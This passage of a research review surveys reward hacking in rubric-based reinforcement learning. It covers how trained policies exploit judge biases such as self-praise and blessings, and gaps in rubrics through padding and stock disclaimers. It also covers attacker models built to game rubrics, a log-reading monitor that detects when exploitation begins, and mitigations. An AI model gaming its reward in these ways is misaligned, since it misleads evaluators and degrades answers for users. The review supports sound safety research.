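In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy discovers them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and another checked only for a particular habit:

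reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer shows the habit, otherwise 0)

The four habits were using certain words, adding blessings, praising one's own answer and following a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each habit on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following. Because they recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to increase the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

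It did so in six of the eight runs. Blessings never caught on in instruction following, and neither did the set format on HealthBench. The other runs differed widely in how soon the policy found the bonus:

| Habit | Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
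| Set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a habit was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the habit was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a habit found mostly in poor answers spreads slowly because those answers get low rubric scores. There were only six runs, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

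On HealthBench, self-praise was the slowest habit to appear and did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with the bonus for certain words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. A run that ended at step 400 would have shown little sign of this drop.

These experiments show that a policy can find and exploit a bias without any hint that it exists. They probably exaggerate how quickly this happens, because a bonus of 0.5 is very large when the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success, and because real biases are less consistent. The habits took hold in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, though they appeared sooner with a larger bonus.

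Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It can read the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down the step at which the exploitation began. Over the six runs, the best version's estimate was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed half of the cases. In all six runs the policy exploited a single strong bias, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms or performance on subtler mixtures of biases.

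### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The training judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had been falling for some time. Jayalath and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, but this helps little if that score comes from the judge the policy has learned to exploit. A panel of frontier models would do better, but grading every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive.

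The *self-internalization gap* needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary replies resemble those it writes with the rubric in its prompt. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten replies to each of 300 questions with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute the probability of those same replies with and without it:

gap = average of [ log p(reply | question) − log p(reply | question, rubric) ] per token

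If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Rezaei and colleagues use self-distillation to train the policy towards a similar goal, but here the comparison is used only to monitor training.

Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. Its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. In the three medical runs with policies of different sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's peak, while the one chosen by the training judge scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. The gap is an accurate signal, but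 using it made little difference because the panel's score hadn't fallen far by the end of training.

The method depends on the policy already writing much better replies with the rubric than without it. Here, the untrained model's medical score under the panel was 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. A rubric from Compute as Teacher might help less, since it comes from the policy's own rollouts. The gap also can't be used to detect a bad criterion, because if the rubric requires the wrong dose, the gap closes as the policy learns to give that dose.

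### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criteria reward it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) proposed leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria whenever its question comes up in training. The judge scores all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The method always keeps at least three criteria and needs no extra calls to the judge.

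In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much per token, graded the test answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. On ResearchQA, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the ResearchQA answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

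| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but slowed the decline that followed. Results for the smaller models were broadly similar, with gains of up to 3 points on HealthBench Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

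Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why dropout might help. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, wₖ the weight of criterion k, and δₖ the rollout's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. Before dividing by the standard deviation, a rollout's advantage is the sum of wₖδₖ. Under random dropout, that sum has:

mean = (1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Dropout shrinks the mean advantage by the same factor for every rollout, so on average it doesn't change which rollouts training favours. But it adds more variance when the advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so the training signal is noisier for a rollout that exploits one criterion than for one that is better on many. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

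In the wrong-dose example, the rollouts differ only on the criterion about the dose. If dropout removes that criterion half the time, half of the updates disappear. In the other half, the advantages are exactly as large as before, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dropout would slow the policy's move towards the wrong dose without stopping it, and it would slow learning from a correct criterion just as much.

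Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both are removed half the time. It improved Claude's scores further for every model size in both fields. On HealthBench Hard, the opposite approach of giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late score of 27.0 against 28.2.

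Compute as Teacher may already get some of this benefit, because the anchor writes a new rubric each time a prompt is repeated. A criterion about one minor detail may not appear twice, but generic criteria such as an empathetic tone probably recur, and those are the easiest to satisfy with a stock phrase.

Stopping training at the right time would have worked better than dropout in these runs. On ResearchQA, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average late in training for the model trained with half the criteria dropped. Dropout is most useful when there is no trustworthy judge to find that peak.

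## What rubrics leave out and how training exploits the gaps

Even a judge that makes no mistakes checks only the criteria it is given, so a policy can raise its score while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers.

Suppose the policy writes two replies that are graded with the earlier rubric for mildly raised blood pressure. One is short and accurate but never acknowledges the user's symptoms, so it meets four of the five criteria. The other is three times as long, meets all five, and suggests ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure, for the user's headaches. The judge correctly scores them 0.8 and 1.0. If these are the only two replies in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1, and training makes the whole second reply more likely, including the advice on ibuprofen.

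Every criterion here is sound, unlike in the wrong-dose example, where one was false. But the rubric lacks a criterion that the bad advice would fail, so a more accurate judge would return the same verdicts.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained and untrained models' replies to 500 questions. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the same three models judged both times, a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

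The judges working without the rubric also scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A factual correctness score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a score of 3 means three or four, so the drop is roughly one more false claim per reply.

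The judges without the rubric still had some guidance. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a reply that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of reply that training had produced. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects these instructions, and a comparison by physicians would be more convincing.

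A better training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall score fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

### Why the criteria mostly ask for more

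Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria is responsible. They had a model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize faults carried 8.6%. The remaining criteria fit neither group.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
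|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on criteria that call for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. Among the criteria about facts, it improved more at mentioning a topic than at making a specific statement, which usually requires more knowledge. It got slightly worse at avoiding particular faults.

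Replies also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers compared replies to the same question across training checkpoints, so that hard questions wouldn't distort the result. Replies that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that false claims increased mainly because the replies made more claims. However, Rezaei and colleagues found that the share of false claims also rose when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so length may not fully explain the increase.

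The imbalance may arise because the rubrics come from RubricHub, a dataset whose criteria a model generates from reference answers. The model can turn each point in a good reference answer into a criterion, but it has to predict the mistakes that other answers might make. There are also far more ways to be misleading or subtly wrong than a rubric could list.

This problem could be worse in Compute as Teacher. Its rollouts contain real mistakes that would be useful for writing negative criteria, but the anchor is supposed to resolve those mistakes when it merges the rollouts, and it then writes the rubric from the merged answer alone. The better the merging works, the less information the rubric writer has about what goes wrong. Of the printed examples, the tuberculosis rubric lists only things to include, while the mastitis rubric has one criterion against adding information. Nobody has counted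 the positive and negative criteria across a full set of its rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that the criteria favour inclusion and that replies became longer and less accurate. They didn't train a second model on rebalanced rubrics, so whether the criteria caused the change in replies is untested. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, edits that named an item without explaining it raised the reward, which supports the causal explanation but doesn't prove it.

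### Questions that the evidence can't settle

Rubrics are hard to write when the best answer is that nobody can tell from the available evidence, because such an answer contains little that a criterion could reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 such tasks. Each pairs a small set of documents with a demand for a conclusion that they don't support. For example, a question may rest on a false premise or require a complete list that nobody could compile. Each task also has a "certificate" that specifies which claims the documents allow and which they rule out.

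In the test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores that answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric. Finally, a verifier, also Claude Opus 5, checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

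One task was to give the probability, as a single percentage, that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with seven criteria worth 100 points. It awarded 15 points each for giving a percentage and not hedging, and 20 for giving 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that no trial exists. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36. A lack of trials doesn't make the probability zero, so this rubric has a false criterion as well as a missing one.

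Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 tasks selected because at least two of three reference writers had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. The attacker never exploited rubrics written faithfully from the certificates on those 45 tasks. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the same certificates define what counts as a violation.

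These rates depend heavily on the verifier. The researchers took 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, together with attacking answers by GPT-5.5 and the scores Claude Haiku had given, and changed only the model that checked for violations:

| Verifier | Rubrics counted as exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

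The other two verifiers flagged all 15 of the answers that Claude flagged, so the verifiers disagree only about the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the 45 honest answers. It may be too strict, but an audit found real defects in some of the honest answers, so those rejections may be correct. A small human check agreed with the original set-up in 38 of 40 cases. Since Claude was the most lenient of the three, the headline range of 8–26% could be too low. Claude Opus 5 ranked first among the rubric writers, but it was also the attacker and the verifier, and the researchers didn't repeat the ranking with another verifier.

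Exploitation is also easier in the experiment than in training, because the attacker reads the rubric, while a policy has to discover the gaps from its rewards. The results show that the gaps exist, but they don't measure how quickly a policy would find them.

Chance also affects whether a rubric can be exploited. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks. The fresh rubrics in Compute as Teacher may therefore have different gaps each time, which would make any one gap harder to exploit.

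### Negative criteria

The simplest remedy is to add criteria that penalize faults. No study covered here has trained otherwise identical models with and without these criteria, but there is some evidence about how much they could help.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, where physicians gave 22.5% of the rubric weight to negative criteria, which penalize faults. Leaving out ties, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of the questions, compared with 27.8% for the RubricHub rubrics. The trained model's overall score without a rubric also fell by less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Both comparisons used the same model, trained on the RubricHub rubrics, but its replies to HealthBench questions had grown much less. Some of the better agreement may therefore reflect smaller changes in the replies rather than the negative criteria.

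A reply can fail a general criterion such as "contains no false statements" only once, so false statements after the first don't lower the reward any further. The untrained model already failed nearly two-thirds of such criteria by weight. The judge also needs enough subject knowledge to recognise a false statement, whereas it can check for a required statement just by reading the reply.

Narrower criteria, such as one against recommending ibuprofen, are easier to judge but catch only the faults that someone foresaw. Goel and colleagues' general guidelines lie somewhere between the two. Scores dropped sharply without them, which is probably the best evidence that checking for faults helps. But even with the guidelines, training made the plans less feasible.

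Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming helps somewhat. When Qin and colleagues added this instruction, exploitation on the 45 difficult tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically clear, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the new rubrics reward refusing to answer questions that do have an answer.

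### New criteria from the policy's current answers

A policy's faults change as it trains, so a rubric written beforehand can't cover all of them. Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in October 2025, adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. For example, if the policy starts praising its own answers, comparing one of them with an answer that contains no self-praise could lead to a criterion against the habit.

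The independent evidence for this method comes from a rival. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, used it as a baseline for their own method, CoCA. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 50.5 | 40.7 |
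| Fixed rubrics | 59.4 | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | 59.5 | 65.4 | 54.3 |
| CoCA | 61.9 | 66.4 | 56.1 |

Online Rubrics Elicitation beat fixed rubrics by 1.3 to 1.4 points on two models and made no real difference on the third. It was a baseline here, and researchers sometimes tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so it may do better when others run it. Zhang and colleagues didn't include it in their checks with additional judges.

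In EvoRubric, by Guan and colleagues, the policy writes the new criteria itself. It writes four sets for each question, which can include criteria with negative points. The frozen initial model screens them, and the set whose scores agree best with those of the other sets goes into a memory of at most ten criteria for that question. Criteria that no longer distinguish the answers are removed, but the original rubric applies throughout. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the sets doesn't establish correctness.

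When judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a held-out judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with EvoRubric averaged 56.3 across five benchmarks, 3.1 points above the best comparable method. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the lead was 2.1 points. Both results are averages over three training runs, so they are more dependable than most in this field. On HealthBench, EvoRubric scored 45.1, compared with 42.3 for a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria.

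EvoRubric is also the only one of these revision methods with a reported human comparison of the final answers. Three annotators compared its answers to 50 medical questions with those of two rivals, which had new criteria from either an untrained model of the same size or GPT-4.1. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the annotators preferred each side, and the rest were ties:

| Quality | EvoRubric | Same-size writer | EvoRubric | GPT-4.1 writer |
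|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 | 28 | 36 | 46 |
| Factual correctness | 40 | 38 | 42 | 44 |
| Conciseness | 54 | 10 | 68 | 14 |
| Relevance | 58 | 12 | 62 | 12 |
| Safety | 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Overall | 42 | 28 | 48 | 38 |

The overall preferences were 21 questions against 14 and 24 against 19, which could easily be chance, but the advantages in conciseness and relevance are much too large to explain that way. This is encouraging because both were among the qualities that deteriorated in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, although EvoRubric's answers were no better in factual correctness. The annotators didn't compare EvoRubric with the untrained model, so training may have made the answers worse and EvoRubric may only have reduced the decline.

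It isn't obvious why the answers were more concise. In the paper's example, a patient asks how to store insulin, and the original rubric covers temperature, duration and sunlight. EvoRubric adds four criteria, on how long each type keeps, how to mix cloudy insulin, how to store pens, and where to check the instructions. These fill real gaps, but each rewards adding information.

New criteria can also introduce errors. The annotators audited the stored criteria for 20 medical questions and found that the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without screening by the frozen model, the share rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. Training without screening still raised the model's HealthBench score from 34.2 to 43.1, but it slightly lowered the score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, from 49.3 to 47.8, a loss that testing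 on HealthBench alone would have missed.

### Adjusting the criteria to the policy's ability

CoCA, the method in the last row of the benchmark table, keeps the existing criteria but changes how demanding they are. The policy writes four answers from the question alone and four with the rubric in its prompt. If all eight meet a criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 makes it stricter. If all eight fail, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the criterion to accept partial progress. When the policy meets a criterion only with the rubric in its prompt, CoCA can use the best of the answers written with the rubric to guide training token by token, much as in self-distillation.

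DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the training rewards and judged the answers, but the gains don't seem to depend on using it as the judge. When Zhang and colleagues had three other models grade the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's medical answers, CoCA beat fixed rubrics by 2.7 to 4.0 points, about the same as its lead with DeepSeek. They don't report human ratings of the answers.

CoCA can tighten a vague criterion, but it can't add a missing one, because each rewrite has to preserve the criterion's original purpose. Relaxing a criterion could also be risky in medicine. If every answer makes a certain harmful recommendation, CoCA may relax the negative criterion to penalize only clear violations, as its instructions specify, and milder versions of the recommendation might escape the penalty.

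Another method from October 2026, RACE (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*), changes the rubric writer instead of individual criteria. One Qwen3-8B model alternates between answering questions and writing rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model judges the answers. When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, RACE checks whether the answers are nearly the same. If so, it skips the group; otherwise, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

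Once too many groups have uniformly high scores, RACE pauses training on answers and trains the model to write rubrics that separate the stored pairs:

reward = (new score of the higher answer − new score of the lower answer) / size of the old gap

A minimum value for the old gap prevents division by zero, and RACE keeps the reward between −1 and 1. When new rubrics stop improving, training on answers resumes.

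The weakness is that the old rubric determines which answer should win. Suppose it omitted accuracy and scored the long reply with the ibuprofen advice slightly higher. A new rubric that penalised the mistake and scored the shorter reply higher would get a negative reward. If the old scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the winner, so the rubric writer may learn to produce rubrics that support an arbitrary choice. RACE restores differences between scores, but this reward does not ensure that the differences are correct.

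RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best competing method, which alternates between training answers and rubrics on a fixed schedule. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and factual knowledge, so most of the scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they provide little evidence about open-ended advice. RACE's rubrics were also better at identifying the preferred answer on two benchmarks for judges. They kept their lead when GPT-5.4 applied them, scoring 62.2 against 57.9 on one benchmark and 65.7 against 63.4 on the other. Chen and colleagues report no human check of the policy's answers.

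### Attacking a rubric before training

The methods above mostly respond to answers that the policy has already produced. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Rubric Armor*, 2026) instead look for a rubric's gaps before training starts. They distinguish between omitted criteria and underspecified ones. In their example of an omitted criterion, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their example of an underspecified one, a rubric asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so an incorrect definition passes.

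RubricArmor, their method, repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms the defect.
2. Another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

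The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 74.0% for the best rival and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. The attacker's deliberately flawed answers were important, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers. The improvement came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics, which grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

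They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures. One of these is AlpacaEval 2.0, on which a judge model chooses between the policy's answer and another model's, with a correction for length:

| Policy | Untrained | Direct rubrics | Best rival | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62% | 18.18% | 22.84% | 24.34% |
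| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93% | 30.24% | 32.38% | 33.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95% | 41.73% | 42.15% | 42.43% |

The gains over the best rival are small, and negligible on Qwen3-4B. The test is still useful because the judge compares whole answers without the training rubric and could notice faults that the rubric omitted. Even the directly written rubrics improved the policies here, unlike in the medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. Rubric training evidently doesn't always make answers worse by this standard, but it is hard to say when it will, because the two comparisons used different questions, models and instructions to the judges.

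GPT-4.1 graded these results, and GPT-4.1-mini had applied the criteria in the tests of rubric quality, so the grader isn't fully independent. The main results include no human ratings, and Yang and colleagues say their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect.

RubricArmor can repair only the defects that its models detect. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the attacker, the repairer and the model that confirmed each defect. If it lacks the fact that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it won't generate advice to take ibuprofen as an example of a bad answer, or flag that advice when it appears. The method worked with four other models, but all are far more capable than the anchors in Compute as Teacher, and the improvement varied widely. On the judge benchmark JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose directly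 written rubrics were already much better. Rubrics from a 4-billion-parameter anchor would have more gaps, but the anchor might also be much worse at detecting them.

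## Self-generated rubrics compared with expert rubrics

Jayalath and colleagues found little difference on HealthBench between training with a model's own rubrics and training with physicians' rubrics, although physicians' rubrics should train a better policy if the model's own leave gaps that a policy can learn to exploit. In March 2026, however, *RubricBench* reported that models choose between two answers far less accurately with their own rubrics than with human ones. Much expensive expert work is unnecessary if the HealthBench result holds generally, but that result is probably a special case if the *RubricBench* finding is the general one.

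### Training on physicians' criteria

Jayalath and colleagues trained each of their three models separately with three rewards. The first used rubrics the anchor wrote, and the second used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics for the same conversations. The third used no rubric, and a judge decided only whether a rollout was equivalent to the merged answer.

| Model | Untrained | Self-generated rubrics | Physicians' rubrics | Match with merged answer |
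|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The self-generated rubrics scored 0.04 higher than the expert rubrics with Gemma, the same with Qwen, and 0.02 lower with Llama. Each score has a standard error of 0.01, so the difference with Llama could easily be noise, but the difference with Gemma is less likely to be.

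A tie is surprising because the physicians' rubrics had a built-in advantage. In the test, GPT-4o applied criteria from the same group of physicians, so a policy trained on their rubrics could learn what those physicians tend to ask for.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the physicians' rubrics. Jayalath and colleagues' reward formula gives equal credit for every criterion a reply meets, but many HealthBench criteria describe things a reply should avoid and carry negative points. If the physicians' run used that formula unchanged, it rewarded replies for errors such as recommending a double dose of warfarin, and the tie would be much less impressive.

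The 750-token limit may also have reduced the gains from the physicians' rubrics. Ye and colleagues got much larger gains from physicians' criteria with a limit about eight times as high. Their model was bigger too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models can learn far more from physicians' criteria than they did here.

The last column of the table is a weak baseline. Its judge was told to be as strict as possible about whether two texts are equivalent, instead of giving the usual 1-to-10 rating. Two free-form medical replies are almost never equivalent, so most groups may have had no matches, leaving the deduction for long replies as the main difference between rollouts. Training would then have favoured short replies over good ones. This is a guess, but it would explain why Llama ended up well below its untrained score.

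In an earlier comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics had a 2.8-point lead over rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. Across the two papers, the difference ranges from 4 points in favour of model-written rubrics to about 3 points in favour of physicians', which isn't enough to establish that either source trains small models better.

### Choosing between two answers

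*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety, with no separate medical category. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, so their rubrics are careful but not expert in the sense that HealthBench's are.

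Seven models then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
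| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, but human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The gap was nearly as large for the strongest judges as for the weakest.

More compute didn't close the gap between self-generated and expert rubrics. The researchers sampled more rubrics and had models revise them repeatedly, but accuracy changed by about a point at most. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria.

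The errors come mainly from the rubrics rather than the judges. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's.

Some of the judges' remaining errors couldn't occur in Compute as Teacher, because its reward only counts the verdicts. For example, one judge found that an answer lacked the complete code the human rubric required but still preferred it for its explanation.

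#### Missing and unmatched criteria

*RubricBench* also compares generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion, and the paper calls these "hallucinations".

"Hallucination" is too strong a word, because it included criteria that were only narrower or broader than a human one. A match required both criteria to accept and reject practically the same answers. In a separate check, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, which covers irrelevant or invented requirements. Models do write more unnecessary criteria than people, but the share is far below 76%.

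In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) show how much these rates depend on the definition of a match. They used a similarity score to compare rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote for HealthBench questions with the physicians' rubrics. The share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' criteria was 8.7% with a match threshold of 0.1 and 55.7% with a threshold of 0.2. At the higher threshold, the model missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria.

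#### Requests that call for a refusal or a caveat

The worst results were on safety, where judges using model-written rubrics were right only 25–39% of the time, compared with 89–95% for human rubrics. Only about 80 pairs concern safety, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Scores this far below 50% mean that the model-written rubrics tended to favour the wrong answer. In the published example, a user asks for explicit content about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's rubric requires the requested details, so a refusal fails it.

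A similar reversal happens when a request is impossible. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into the format of another database, MongoDB, and handles "all the cases", which nobody can realistically write. The human rubric requires acknowledging this, defining a subset of cases to support, and writing code for them. The model's rubric treats full coverage as possible and requires particular libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned. It therefore favours an answer that falsely claims to handle everything over one that states its limits.

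The example may be less clear-cut than it looks. Elsewhere, the paper describes an answer to the same request that has comments in place of the conversion logic. If this is the same answer, it was honest but left much of the task undone.

Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric rewards an answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings, and fails one that asks for the rate. Qin and colleagues found the same weakness in rubrics for questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied documents.

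### What experts put in their criteria

Dhole and Agichtein give a medical example of what model-written rubrics leave out. A person in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' 14 criteria include first aid for heavy bleeding and for a prolapsed umbilical cord. They also penalize advice to perform manoeuvres that someone in labour can't do alone. Qwen3-14B's ten criteria sensibly cover urgent transfer and a list of warning signs, but not first aid for either emergency.

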